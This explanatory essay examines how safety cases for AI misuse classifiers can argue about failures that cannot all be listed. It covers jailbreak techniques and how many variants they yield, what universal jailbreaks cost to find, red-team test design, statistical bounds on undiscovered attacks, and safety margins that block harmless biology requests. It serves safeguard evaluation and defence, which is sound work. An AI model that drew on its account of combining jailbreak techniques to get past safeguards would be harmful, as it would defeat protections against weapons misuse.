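# How safety cases should argue about AI misuse classifiers whose failures cannot all be listed

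## What is a safety case, and why can a classifier's failures not all be listed?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the railways write them, often before a major decision such as whether to put a system into service. AI developers and governments have taken up the idea in the past few years because some AI models now have capabilities that would be dangerous if misused.

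Misuse is one of the harder subjects for a safety case. A model that helps a researcher develop a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon from the same pathogen. Developers release such models with safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting harmful help. One common safeguard is the classifier, an automated system that reads requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks or flags those it judges harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, and some people work hard to cause them. A developer who relies on a classifier has to argue that it lowers the risk enough, even though nobody can list every way it might fail.

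### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, proofs, expert judgement, records of procedures) supports the smallest claims. The case holds only within its scope, which specifies the model, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

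Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case therefore has to address the outcome rather than just the procedure. A developer who shows only that it tested its classifier with the best available methods has not made a safety case. Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly think they are effective, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that some critics think they create false assurance.

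Completeness matters a great deal in safety cases for classifiers. To show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer might split that risk into scenarios and address each one. This step is valid only if the split leaves out nothing important. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) therefore include completeness in their diagrams as a separate claim that needs its own support.

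### What a classifier does

Classifiers differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers it, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone can look plainly harmful next to its question. A probe reads the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that probes need very little computation to run but usually have to be retrained for each new version of a model.

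Developers combine these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a larger classifier and a probe judge them together. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set that stage to flag exchanges on weak evidence. OpenAI likewise added classifiers that read activations when it released GPT-5.6, as well as training the model to refuse and searching past traffic for abuse.

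A written policy defines what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic uses a model to generate many sample requests and answers from such rules, then trains the classifier on them.

What comes out of a typical classifier is a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Write $s(x)$ for the score of an exchange $x$ and $t$ for the threshold. The two error rates are then

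$$\text{false positives: } P(s(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ harmless}), \qquad \text{false negatives: } P(s(x) < t \mid x \text{ harmful}).$$

Lowering $t$ blocks more of both groups, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a classifier that separates the two groups better. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

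A developer cannot measure the two rates in the same way, even though they look symmetrical in the formula. Anyone who runs a chatbot can estimate the false-positive rate by sampling harmless traffic, which is plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they compared classifier designs. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then tested what attackers could get past each one. Measuring the false-negative rate requires a distribution of harmful requests, which the attackers choose. A figure such as 4.4% therefore describes one set of 10,000 prompts and would change with a different set.

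Because missing a harmful request can do serious harm, developers deliberately err towards blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin can be very wide. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and handed them to a weaker model. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), rewritten rules and retraining had cut those handovers by about 85%.

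### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

A classifier's failures would matter little to a safety case if the model behind it were harmless, and for years that was roughly true. Developers relied on an inability argument, which is the claim that the model cannot do the harm even with every safeguard switched off. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make such an argument. A red team, a group engaged to attack a system and find its weaknesses before others do, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted model. It then designs tasks that anyone following those routes would have to complete. If the model fails the tasks even after further training aimed at them, the developer concludes that it cannot be used to cause a catastrophe by those routes, whether or not the classifier works.

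A safeguard argument accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that safeguards stop it. (Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, and they apply it to models that misbehave on their own as well as to human misuse.) Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They assume that tests have shown the unguarded model to give meaningful uplift, which is the extra harm an actor could do by using the model. That result rules out an inability argument, so the rest of their case is about safeguards.

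Developers have since reached that point. In an early step, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and applied the matching safeguards, without definitive evidence that it had those capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its own policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model has reached that level and can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An inability argument therefore fails once the developer can no longer show that the danger is absent, which can happen well before anyone demonstrates the danger.

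Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Because the underlying capabilities are the same, an inability argument would justify general release of both configurations or neither, so the safety case for Fable has to rest on what the safeguards do.

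### Where lists of failures run out

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis is a standard way for engineers to argue that a protective system works. They divide the system into components, list the ways each can fail (its failure modes), trace the effects and provide a remedy for each. For example, a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and for each of these failures the designer adds a second valve, an alarm or an inspection. The list is reasonably complete because the parts can be counted, each has a known function, and there are long records of past breakdowns. Clymer and colleagues modelled their 2024 framework for AI safety cases on this method, and one component they mention is a model paired with a classifier that monitors its output.

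The method works badly for a learned classifier. When the classifier passes a harmful request, the hardware and code have worked as built, and the fault lies in the mapping from text to score that training produced, which nobody can inspect line by line. There are also too many possible inputs to check. A fifty-word message from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take $10^{200}$ forms, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones are still far too many to list. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario of a general-purpose model one by one. Clymer and colleagues concede in their 2024 framework that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, and ask only that it be good enough compared with real attackers.

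Failure modes that no list contains (unenumerated failure modes) have at least three sources, and more effort on one source does little to address the others.

Ordinary misclassification requires no skill from the attacker. Someone asks for something harmful in plain words, and the classifier scores the request too low. Many biology requests are prone to this error, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a request about growing it may read the same whether a vaccine developer or an attacker sends it. Testing can also miss rare inputs. If the classifier misreads a type of request that turns up once in ten million, a test on 100,000 randomly sampled requests has about a 1% chance of including one, while a service that handles a billion requests will receive about a hundred.

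Unforeseen harms come from gaps in the policy. If the people who wrote it never thought of some dangerous use, the training examples do not cover it, and the classifier may let it through while still following the policy. Measured accuracy does not reveal the miss, because a test that grades answers by the same policy will count it as a correct decision. Goemans and colleagues faced the same problem with cyberattacks. They thought it feasible to list the most relevant kinds of conventional attack, which are familiar from past experience, but that it might not be possible to foresee new kinds that AI makes possible. For those, they rely on watching for novel attacks after release and revising the safety case when one appears.

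A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People who write jailbreaks search for the classifier's mistakes deliberately, whereas ordinary users come across them by accident. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it unlocks. Some jailbreaks unlock only answers in the safety margin, which the classifier blocks as a precaution even though they are probably harmless. Others unlock one specific harmful behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has one can keep using it for new requests.

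Studies define "universal" differently. Anthropic's first bug-bounty programme for its classifiers, reported in February 2025, required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but they used a stricter test for their headline finding that none turned up. That test required answers to all eight questions, in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2025 example, require a procedure that can turn any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. A jailbreak that works on six of eight questions would therefore meet the majority definition but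 fail the other tests.

The same study gives an idea of how many jailbreaks there are to list. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 are optional additions, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are follow-up messages. The 21 optional additions alone can be combined in $2^{21}$ ways, about two million, and pairing each combination with each of the 23 carriers makes 48 million. Allowing one change of form or none multiplies the figure by up to 18. After discarding combinations that do not fit together, Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million variants, of which they ran 1,500. Trying them all with a single harmful question on a single model, at one attempt per second, would take over three years.

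Many of the hundred million variants share a mechanism, and one repair may close thousands of them at once, but developers have no complete list of mechanisms either. After outside red-teamers had spent thousands of hours on the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues tested the classifiers further and found two broad classes of what they call novel vulnerabilities. Timm and colleagues say that their 67 techniques are not meant to be exhaustive. Their count also excludes all attacks that adapt each attempt to the target's previous response, and such attacks have no fixed set of variants to count. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and expects people to keep finding jailbreaks of Fable 5. A classical hazard analysis depends on the claim that its list of failures is complete. Nothing supports that claim here, so a safety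 case for a classifier has to reach its objective without it.

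## What should the case claim about the classifier?

The claim at the top of a safety case determines what evidence the developer needs. For a classifier there are four main candidates, and each asks less of the classifier than the one before:

- No jailbreak exists.
- No universal jailbreak exists.
- Finding a universal jailbreak costs a named kind of attacker more than a stated amount.
- With the safeguards in place, expected harm stays below a threshold $T$.

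### Claiming that no jailbreak exists

Testing cannot establish that a classifier has no jailbreaks, and a single jailbreak refutes the claim even if it unlocks nothing dangerous. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a failure shows a system is insecure, but a system that has never failed may be secure or may have a flaw that nobody has found. Software engineers can sometimes make a narrower negative claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* gives the example of claiming that a program does not contain specific weaknesses, which a reviewer can look for one at a time. A reviewer cannot rule out all jailbreaks this way, because a jailbreak can exploit a weakness that nobody has specified.

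The claim is also probably false. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think it might not be possible to train models to be totally robust to jailbreaks. They point out that researchers have written over 9,000 papers on inputs that fool image classifiers, and that anyone with access to such a classifier's internals can still easily find an input that fools it. For text, it is unclear how anyone would check that the problem had been solved.

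A developer can make the weaker claim that no universal jailbreak exists, which minor and narrow jailbreaks do not refute, but this claim is also unprovable because it still covers everything an attacker could type. Tests can only refute it or fail to refute it. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of known techniques on each of four models. Of the expert-designed combinations, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues do not conclude that those two models are secure.

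Whether a universal jailbreak exists is also only loosely connected to harm. If a skilled team would need years to find one, it endangers nobody for now. And a classifier with no universal jailbreak may still let through the few answers a particular attacker needs.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

A cost claim is about how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, allowing that one may exist. Timm and colleagues estimate from their random search that finding one costs about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that withstood every attempt, they can give only a rough lower bound on the cost, assuming a universal jailbreak exists.

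Those prices apply to an attacker who searches at random with the same toolkit. Experts with that toolkit found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models, so their cost would be different. Developers therefore have to specify the attacker when they claim a cost. Herley criticises the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because it is so vague that nobody can ever show the condition has been met. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute advises developers to state their assumptions and which threat actors their safeguards should stop. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2025 example, choose a "novice", meaning a person with little or no experience in the field and less than \$30,000 to spend.

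An attacker of the named kind refutes the claim by getting past the classifier with less effort than the claim states. If the claim is about an average, refuting it takes several such attackers. Although the classifier's failures cannot all be listed, the developer can still support the claim by hiring people at least as capable as the attacker and measuring how long they take to find one.

But the price of a jailbreak can collapse once somebody publishes it, because others can then use it for free, so a claim about cost holds only for the date on which someone last checked it. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore pays people who report jailbreaks, and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay.

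### Moving from failures to consequences

The fourth candidate, that expected harm stays below $T$, is the one that Clymer and colleagues defend. To see why it needs no complete list, suppose that a classifier has an unknown number of holes. A developer who reasons hole by hole has to bound the harm that comes through each one and add up the results, and a single missing hole spoils the sum. The alternative is to estimate the total directly:

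$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{harm per success}.$$

The share of would-be misusers who succeed includes people who exploit weaknesses the developer doesn't know about. Clymer and colleagues estimate this share from the time red-teamers need to get harmful help by any means. An "uplift model" then converts that time into an estimate of harm.

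The more forbidden answers an attacker needs, the easier the harm claim is to support. Suppose a project requires 200 of them and each takes five hours of jailbreaking. That is 1,000 hours of work, and many attackers will give up. But a universal jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find would remove most of that work. If a single answer is enough to do great harm, the first jailbreak anyone finds may be all an attacker needs, and the harm claim becomes almost as hard to defend as the claim that no jailbreak exists. Clymer and colleagues accept that their case is difficult to justify for such threats.

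Of the four claims, the harm claim requires the least of the classifier, but it requires more in other respects. Even if nobody could jailbreak the safeguards, the written policy might omit a dangerous use, or a thief might copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the model without the classifier. Either event could push harm above $T$ without refuting any of the other three claims.

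It is also the hardest to refute by watching what happens. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure makes a difference would probably require observing millions of users for several years. Developers of AI models are concerned with far rarer events. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is one in ten million or one in a thousand, so critics have to test the case's premises instead of waiting for its conclusion to fail.

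### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues set out those premises as a tree. In the table, $X$ is a class of risks and $Y$ is one pathway to harm within it. The three claims in bold do the work that a complete list of failures would otherwise do. (The paper has no C2.2.1.1.)

| Label | Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The AI assistant does not raise risk in class $X$ above $T$ | C1, C2 and C3 |
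| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along pathway $Y$ | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| C2 | With safeguards in place and procedures followed, risk through $Y$ stays below $T$ | C2.1 to C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing risk approach $T$ | Stated procedures |
| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give a cautious upper bound on risk a month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
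| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test errs on the side of caution | The four claims below |
| **C2.2.1.2** | **The test requests represent what people pursuing $Y$ would ask for** | Expert assessment |
| **C2.2.1.3** | **The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones** | Comparison of the two versions |
| **C2.2.1.4** | **Red-teamers are more competent on average than novices, with competitive resources and good incentives** | Hiring, pay and access |
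| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is implausible |
| C2.2.2 | The estimate of how much time account bans cost an attacker is cautious | A separate red team and expert adjustment |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.4 | It also bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations and expert assessment |
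| C2.3 | The current bound for a month ahead is below $T$ | Definition of the threshold |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and remain effective | Procedures, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them |

C2.2.1.2 still relies on a list of what an attacker needs to find out, which red-teamers may ask for in any words they like. This list is far shorter than a list of all possible prompts, and experts can review it. The experts choose requests from every stage of the pathway, in roughly the proportions that a malicious person would need. The team that builds the safeguards never sees these requests, since otherwise it could fit the classifier to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use milder substitutes, but then has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the real ones just as thoroughly.

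The method is weakest where there are many routes to harm, as with malicious software. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, because anyone who cannot get the model's help with those probably cannot get it with the rest. The safety case needs separate evidence for that inference.

The worked example shows how C2.2.1.3 can go wrong. The deployed system repairs known holes every 24 hours. The tested system also repairs them after three successful requests if that happens sooner, so in this respect it is stronger than the deployed one. Clymer and colleagues still call the test cautious because experts judge that a novice cannot use more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, and an attacker can benefit from thirty answers before the next repair, the test understates the risk.

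Most of the evidence for C2.2.1.4 is about how the developer recruits and treats its red team. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than their peers. It gives them no shares in the company, because shareholders would have a reason to let the model pass. Outsiders in a bug-bounty programme earn money only when they succeed. Red-teamers may attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

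This makes it quite plausible that the average red-teamer outperforms the average novice. But after release, far more people try to get past the safeguards than any developer can hire, and even if most of them fail, one may find a universal jailbreak and share it with the others. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues keep the red team working throughout deployment and add the one-month rule in C2.1.

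C1 brings back the kind of completeness claim that the three bold claims were supposed to avoid. The claim is that no other pathway matters, and the evidence for it is expert assessment. A list of pathways is much shorter than a list of jailbreaks, so this is more plausible than a claim about all possible prompts, but it still needs defending. So does the restriction to novices, because a case about people with less than \$30,000 does not cover state weapons programmes. When Anthropic explained its biology safeguards in August 2026, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warned that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate them.

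### Google DeepMind's version

Shah and colleagues describe a less detailed misuse safety case with the same purpose. A developer who can no longer rely on an inability argument has to argue that its measures make misuse risk "tolerably low", a level Shah and colleagues do not quantify. The measures include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use with classifiers, limiting access to vetted users and protecting the weights from theft.

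If a developer's own staff cannot misuse a model, it does not follow that outsiders cannot, because an outsider may try much harder. Clymer and colleagues address this by choosing red-teamers who are better than the attacker. Shah and colleagues also propose making the target easier, by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work or by loosening the thresholds at which the classifiers block. If red-teamers fail against a loosened classifier, the developer has some reason to think that a more determined attacker would fail against the normal one, though how much more determined is unknown.

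Shah and colleagues also have the red team test the safety case itself by picking an assumption it depends on and looking for situations in which that assumption is false. Their example is the assumption that the classifiers detect when a user is trying to learn about one particular step in making a biological weapon. Read strictly, this is another claim that no failure exists, so one missed request refutes it. The developer then has to decide, without an estimate of the risk, whether the case as a whole still holds. Shah and colleagues write that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk requires more research.

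The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the tree from Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, as one way to fill this gap. In the tree, a newly found jailbreak shortens the time an attacker needs, and the uplift model converts that change into a new estimate of risk. The estimate is rough, since Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but it gives the developer and its critics a specific number to argue about. Google DeepMind's version deals better with the theft of model weights. Shah and colleagues treat theft as one of the main routes to misuse and describe defences against it, whereas Clymer and colleagues largely assume it away in C3. Their assumption is reasonable if the attackers are novices, but it would not be if the attacker were a state.

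### The safety margin

If the safety case makes a claim about harm, developers can also support it with a safety margin, which makes many of the classifier's failures harmless. Suppose the classifier blocks exchanges that score $t$ or higher, and truly harmful exchanges normally score at least $t + m$, where $m$ is the width of the margin. A jailbreak that lowers scores by $d$ releases exchanges that would normally have scored between $t$ and $t + d$. If $d$ is no larger than $m$, all of these exchanges are harmless.

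Such a jailbreak disproves the claim that no jailbreak exists, but not the claim about harm. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category, including the one that had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also block a middle band of ambiguous requests that both defenders and attackers make, such as requests to find security flaws. An attacker who gets past the margin may therefore reach material that is only sometimes dangerous before reaching anything clearly harmful, such as help with chaining exploits.

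The margin protects only against jailbreaks that lower a harmful request's score slightly, and nothing guarantees a limit on $d$. A universal jailbreak can lower the scores of the most harmful requests enough to pass any margin that leaves the model usable. The margin also doesn't help with harmful requests that the classifier scores as clearly innocent, or with dangers that the policy's writers never considered. It makes small errors less harmful, which is useful if most errors are small, but the developer has to show that they are.

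Widening the margin also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which one in a million is harmful. Widening the margin to block another 0.1% of traffic refuses about a million requests to stop, at best, a thousand harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those thousand could do. Anthropic thought the trade was worthwhile for biology because the alternative was to delay Fable 5's general release by further weeks or months. After the August update, users could ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. The classifiers still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not yet use the model for their work.

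Narrowing a margin to reduce false alarms also changes the safety case, because errors that were harmless with the wider margin may become harmful. Anthropic reported that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It published a figure for the reduction in false alarms but none for harmful requests the narrower margin might miss.

### Does a weaker claim define the problem away?

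A sceptic could object that a developer that failed to show its classifier is secure has simply picked a claim it can meet. Herley shows how this happens with passwords. If "more secure" means "withstands more guesses", then a longer password is more secure by definition, but that doesn't show whether people who use one suffer fewer break-ins. Similarly, a developer that defines "safe" as having no jailbreak that works on more than 75% of its test questions can meet that standard while knowing very little about harm. The objection is a good one against the two middle claims whenever a developer treats them as the goal, because the developer chooses the cut-off, the attacker and the price.

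This objection is weaker against the harm claim. People want to prevent jailbreaks because of the harm that may follow, so the harm claim is much closer to the original problem than the claim that no jailbreak exists. The developer can still make the harm claim too easy to satisfy by setting $T$ too high or leaving awkward harms out of class $X$. In Clymer and colleagues' example, $T$ may come from risk levels in the developer's own safety policy.

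Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that regulators and users, as well as developers, need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. They write from the tradition of safety engineering, where critics call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". They also describe a principle in British safety regulation under which whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A fixed threshold creates no such obligation. A developer whose estimated risk is half of $T$ could leave an easily repaired hole open and still satisfy C0. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to repair it anyway, but their tree does not require it.

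The other half of the objection is that nobody can show the developer is wrong, since the harm is too rare to observe. Herley offers a useful test of whether the premises can be shown false. If someone wrongly assumes that attackers *cannot* do something, a successful attack exposes the mistake. C2.2.1.4 passes this test fairly well, because a novice who gets through faster than the paid red team is evidence against it. Investigators could also find evidence against C2.2.1.2, if people misuse the model with requests unlike any in the test set. C1 is more worrying, because new capability tests can show that it is false only for pathways that someone thinks to test, and for the others the first evidence may be the harm itself.

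## What can testing a sample of attacks prove?

Much of the evidence in a safety case for a classifier comes from test attacks, which cover only a tiny part of what attackers could try. The developer therefore has to infer from these tests how the classifier would handle other attacks. Statisticians can make this kind of inference precisely if the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but that condition is hard to meet for a classifier.

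### When no attack gets through

Suppose a tester picks $n$ attacks independently and at random from some pool, and an unknown share $p$ of the pool would get past the safeguards. Each attack fails with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, such a clean result is very unlikely. The tester can therefore rule out every value of $p$ that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

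$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$. The bound is about 3% after 100 attacks with no success and about 0.3% after 1,000, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many attacks.

The bound holds "at 95% confidence", which means that if the true share were above the bound, a test of this size would have found one or more successful attacks at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the share is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester also needs a view, formed before the test, of how good the classifier was likely to be.

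### FAR.AI's test of four models

The test that Timm and colleagues ran for FAR.AI in July 2026 suits this method because they took most of their sample at random from a defined pool of more than 100 million variants. They spread the 1,000 random picks evenly over the 23 carrier techniques and chose the other ingredients at random. An experienced red-teamer put the remaining 500 together by hand.

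The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them ask for technical information with little or no legitimate use, and the other half are more general but plainly harmful. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three rounds:

1. They ran each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if at least four worked.
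2. They ran the survivors on 24 new requests and again required half to work.
3. They ran whatever was left on all 72 requests and applied their 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak.

Of the 1,000 random variants, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 (95% interval about 5% to 8%) and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 1.1% to 2.8%). None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference between the models is too large to be luck. If 1.8% of the attacks in the pool worked against Claude Fable 5, the same rate as in the Gemini sample, the chance of finding no successes in 1,000 tries would be $0.982^{1000}$, or about one in 77 million. The test is strong evidence for comparing how well the four models resist known techniques.

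This result is much weaker evidence that the two better models have no universal jailbreak. Even with no successes in 1,000 random variants, up to 0.3% of all variants could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. Those could all use the same carrier technique. Each carrier was tested with only about 43 random variants, so even with no successes, nearly 7% of its variants could work.

More sampling would lower the 300,000 figure, but sampling is a poor way to find something very rare. If exactly one variant in the pool were universal, a tester would have to run 95 million variants to have a 95% chance of finding it.

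The $n$ in the formula is 1,000, even though the first round alone sent 40,000 requests to each model. The claim is about variants, and requests that use the same variant tend to succeed or fail together. A developer who put 40,000 into the formula would get a bound 40 times too low.

Grading errors also affect the result. Three automated graders scored each answer, and an answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. People labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the true jailbreaks, even a variant that worked every time would score about 67% and usually fall short of 75%.

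The misses were probably not spread that evenly, since ten of the red-teamer's variants counted as universal in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. But the graders may well have missed some universal jailbreaks. If they caught only half, the bound for the two better models would double to 0.6%.

Nobody knows the graders' miss rate for those two models. All 246 true jailbreaks among the labelled answers came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 200 labelled answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models contained none, so there was nothing for the graders to miss. Graders can also mark safe answers as unsafe. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights are public and found that the automated graders tended to make this error. It makes a safeguard look worse than it is, so it is a smaller problem for a safety case than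 a missed jailbreak.

### Turning zero jailbreaks into a price

To put a price on finding a universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through the pool in random order and tries each variant on eight requests. If at least four work, the attacker continues to about a hundred requests to confirm that the variant is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is roughly

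$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per variant} \times \text{variants tried per success}.$$

A correction then raises the estimated effort of finding a successful attack when the successful variants are near-copies of each other. An attacker is less likely to come across any of ten versions of one idea than any of ten separate ideas.

If no variant succeeds, the last factor is infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with 3, the largest expected number of successes consistent with seeing none, at 95% confidence. At 3 successes per 1,000 variants, an attacker would try about 330 on average before finding one that works, which would cost \$14,200 at the test's prices. Timm and colleagues report this as the minimum an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

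This figure depends heavily on how many variants are tested. If Timm and colleagues had run 10,000 random variants and still found nothing, the same calculation would have given about \$142,000 for the same model. The bound is also \$14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where no random variant was universal, although both models did badly in the other domains.

The bound is also an average, so some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of the variants worked, nearly one attacker in ten would find a working one after spending a tenth of the average. This matters when there are many attackers, because one who finds a working variant can share it with the rest.

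The dollar amount is rough. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at \$24, which is the money spent in the test divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The calculation for an attacker who needs only one gives \$206. The published cost floor of \$14,200 is the same whether or not the attacker screens variants first. By the formula, screening should save most of the attempts against a well-defended model, so the floor for an efficient attacker might be considerably lower.

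FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety". To use the floor in a claim about novices, a developer would have to show that novices search no better than FAR.AI's random procedure.

### Kinds of attack that nobody has seen

When some attacks do get through, the tester has more to work with. Suppose a red team has recorded 200 successful attacks and sorted them by how they work. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, but 12 kinds turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is

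$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{successful attacks}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%.$$

We can see why by imagining that each of the 200 attacks in turn had come last. The attack would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 199, which is true of 12 of the 200. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book.

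The 6% is a share of successful attacks. If the red team needed 10,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds in a new way is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If the developer successfully repairs every kind of hole the red team found and opens no new ones, the success rate should fall from 2% to roughly 0.12%, provided that attackers keep attacking in the same way.

Software testers already use the method to estimate residual risk. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see whether any cause a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest. Each route an input takes through the tested code is a species, and the number of species seen only once indicates how many inputs would still take a new route.

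In his example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used image library and found no crash. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had appeared only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input takes a new route. A crash that nobody has seen also counts as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than that. After a day the estimate had fallen to eight in ten million.

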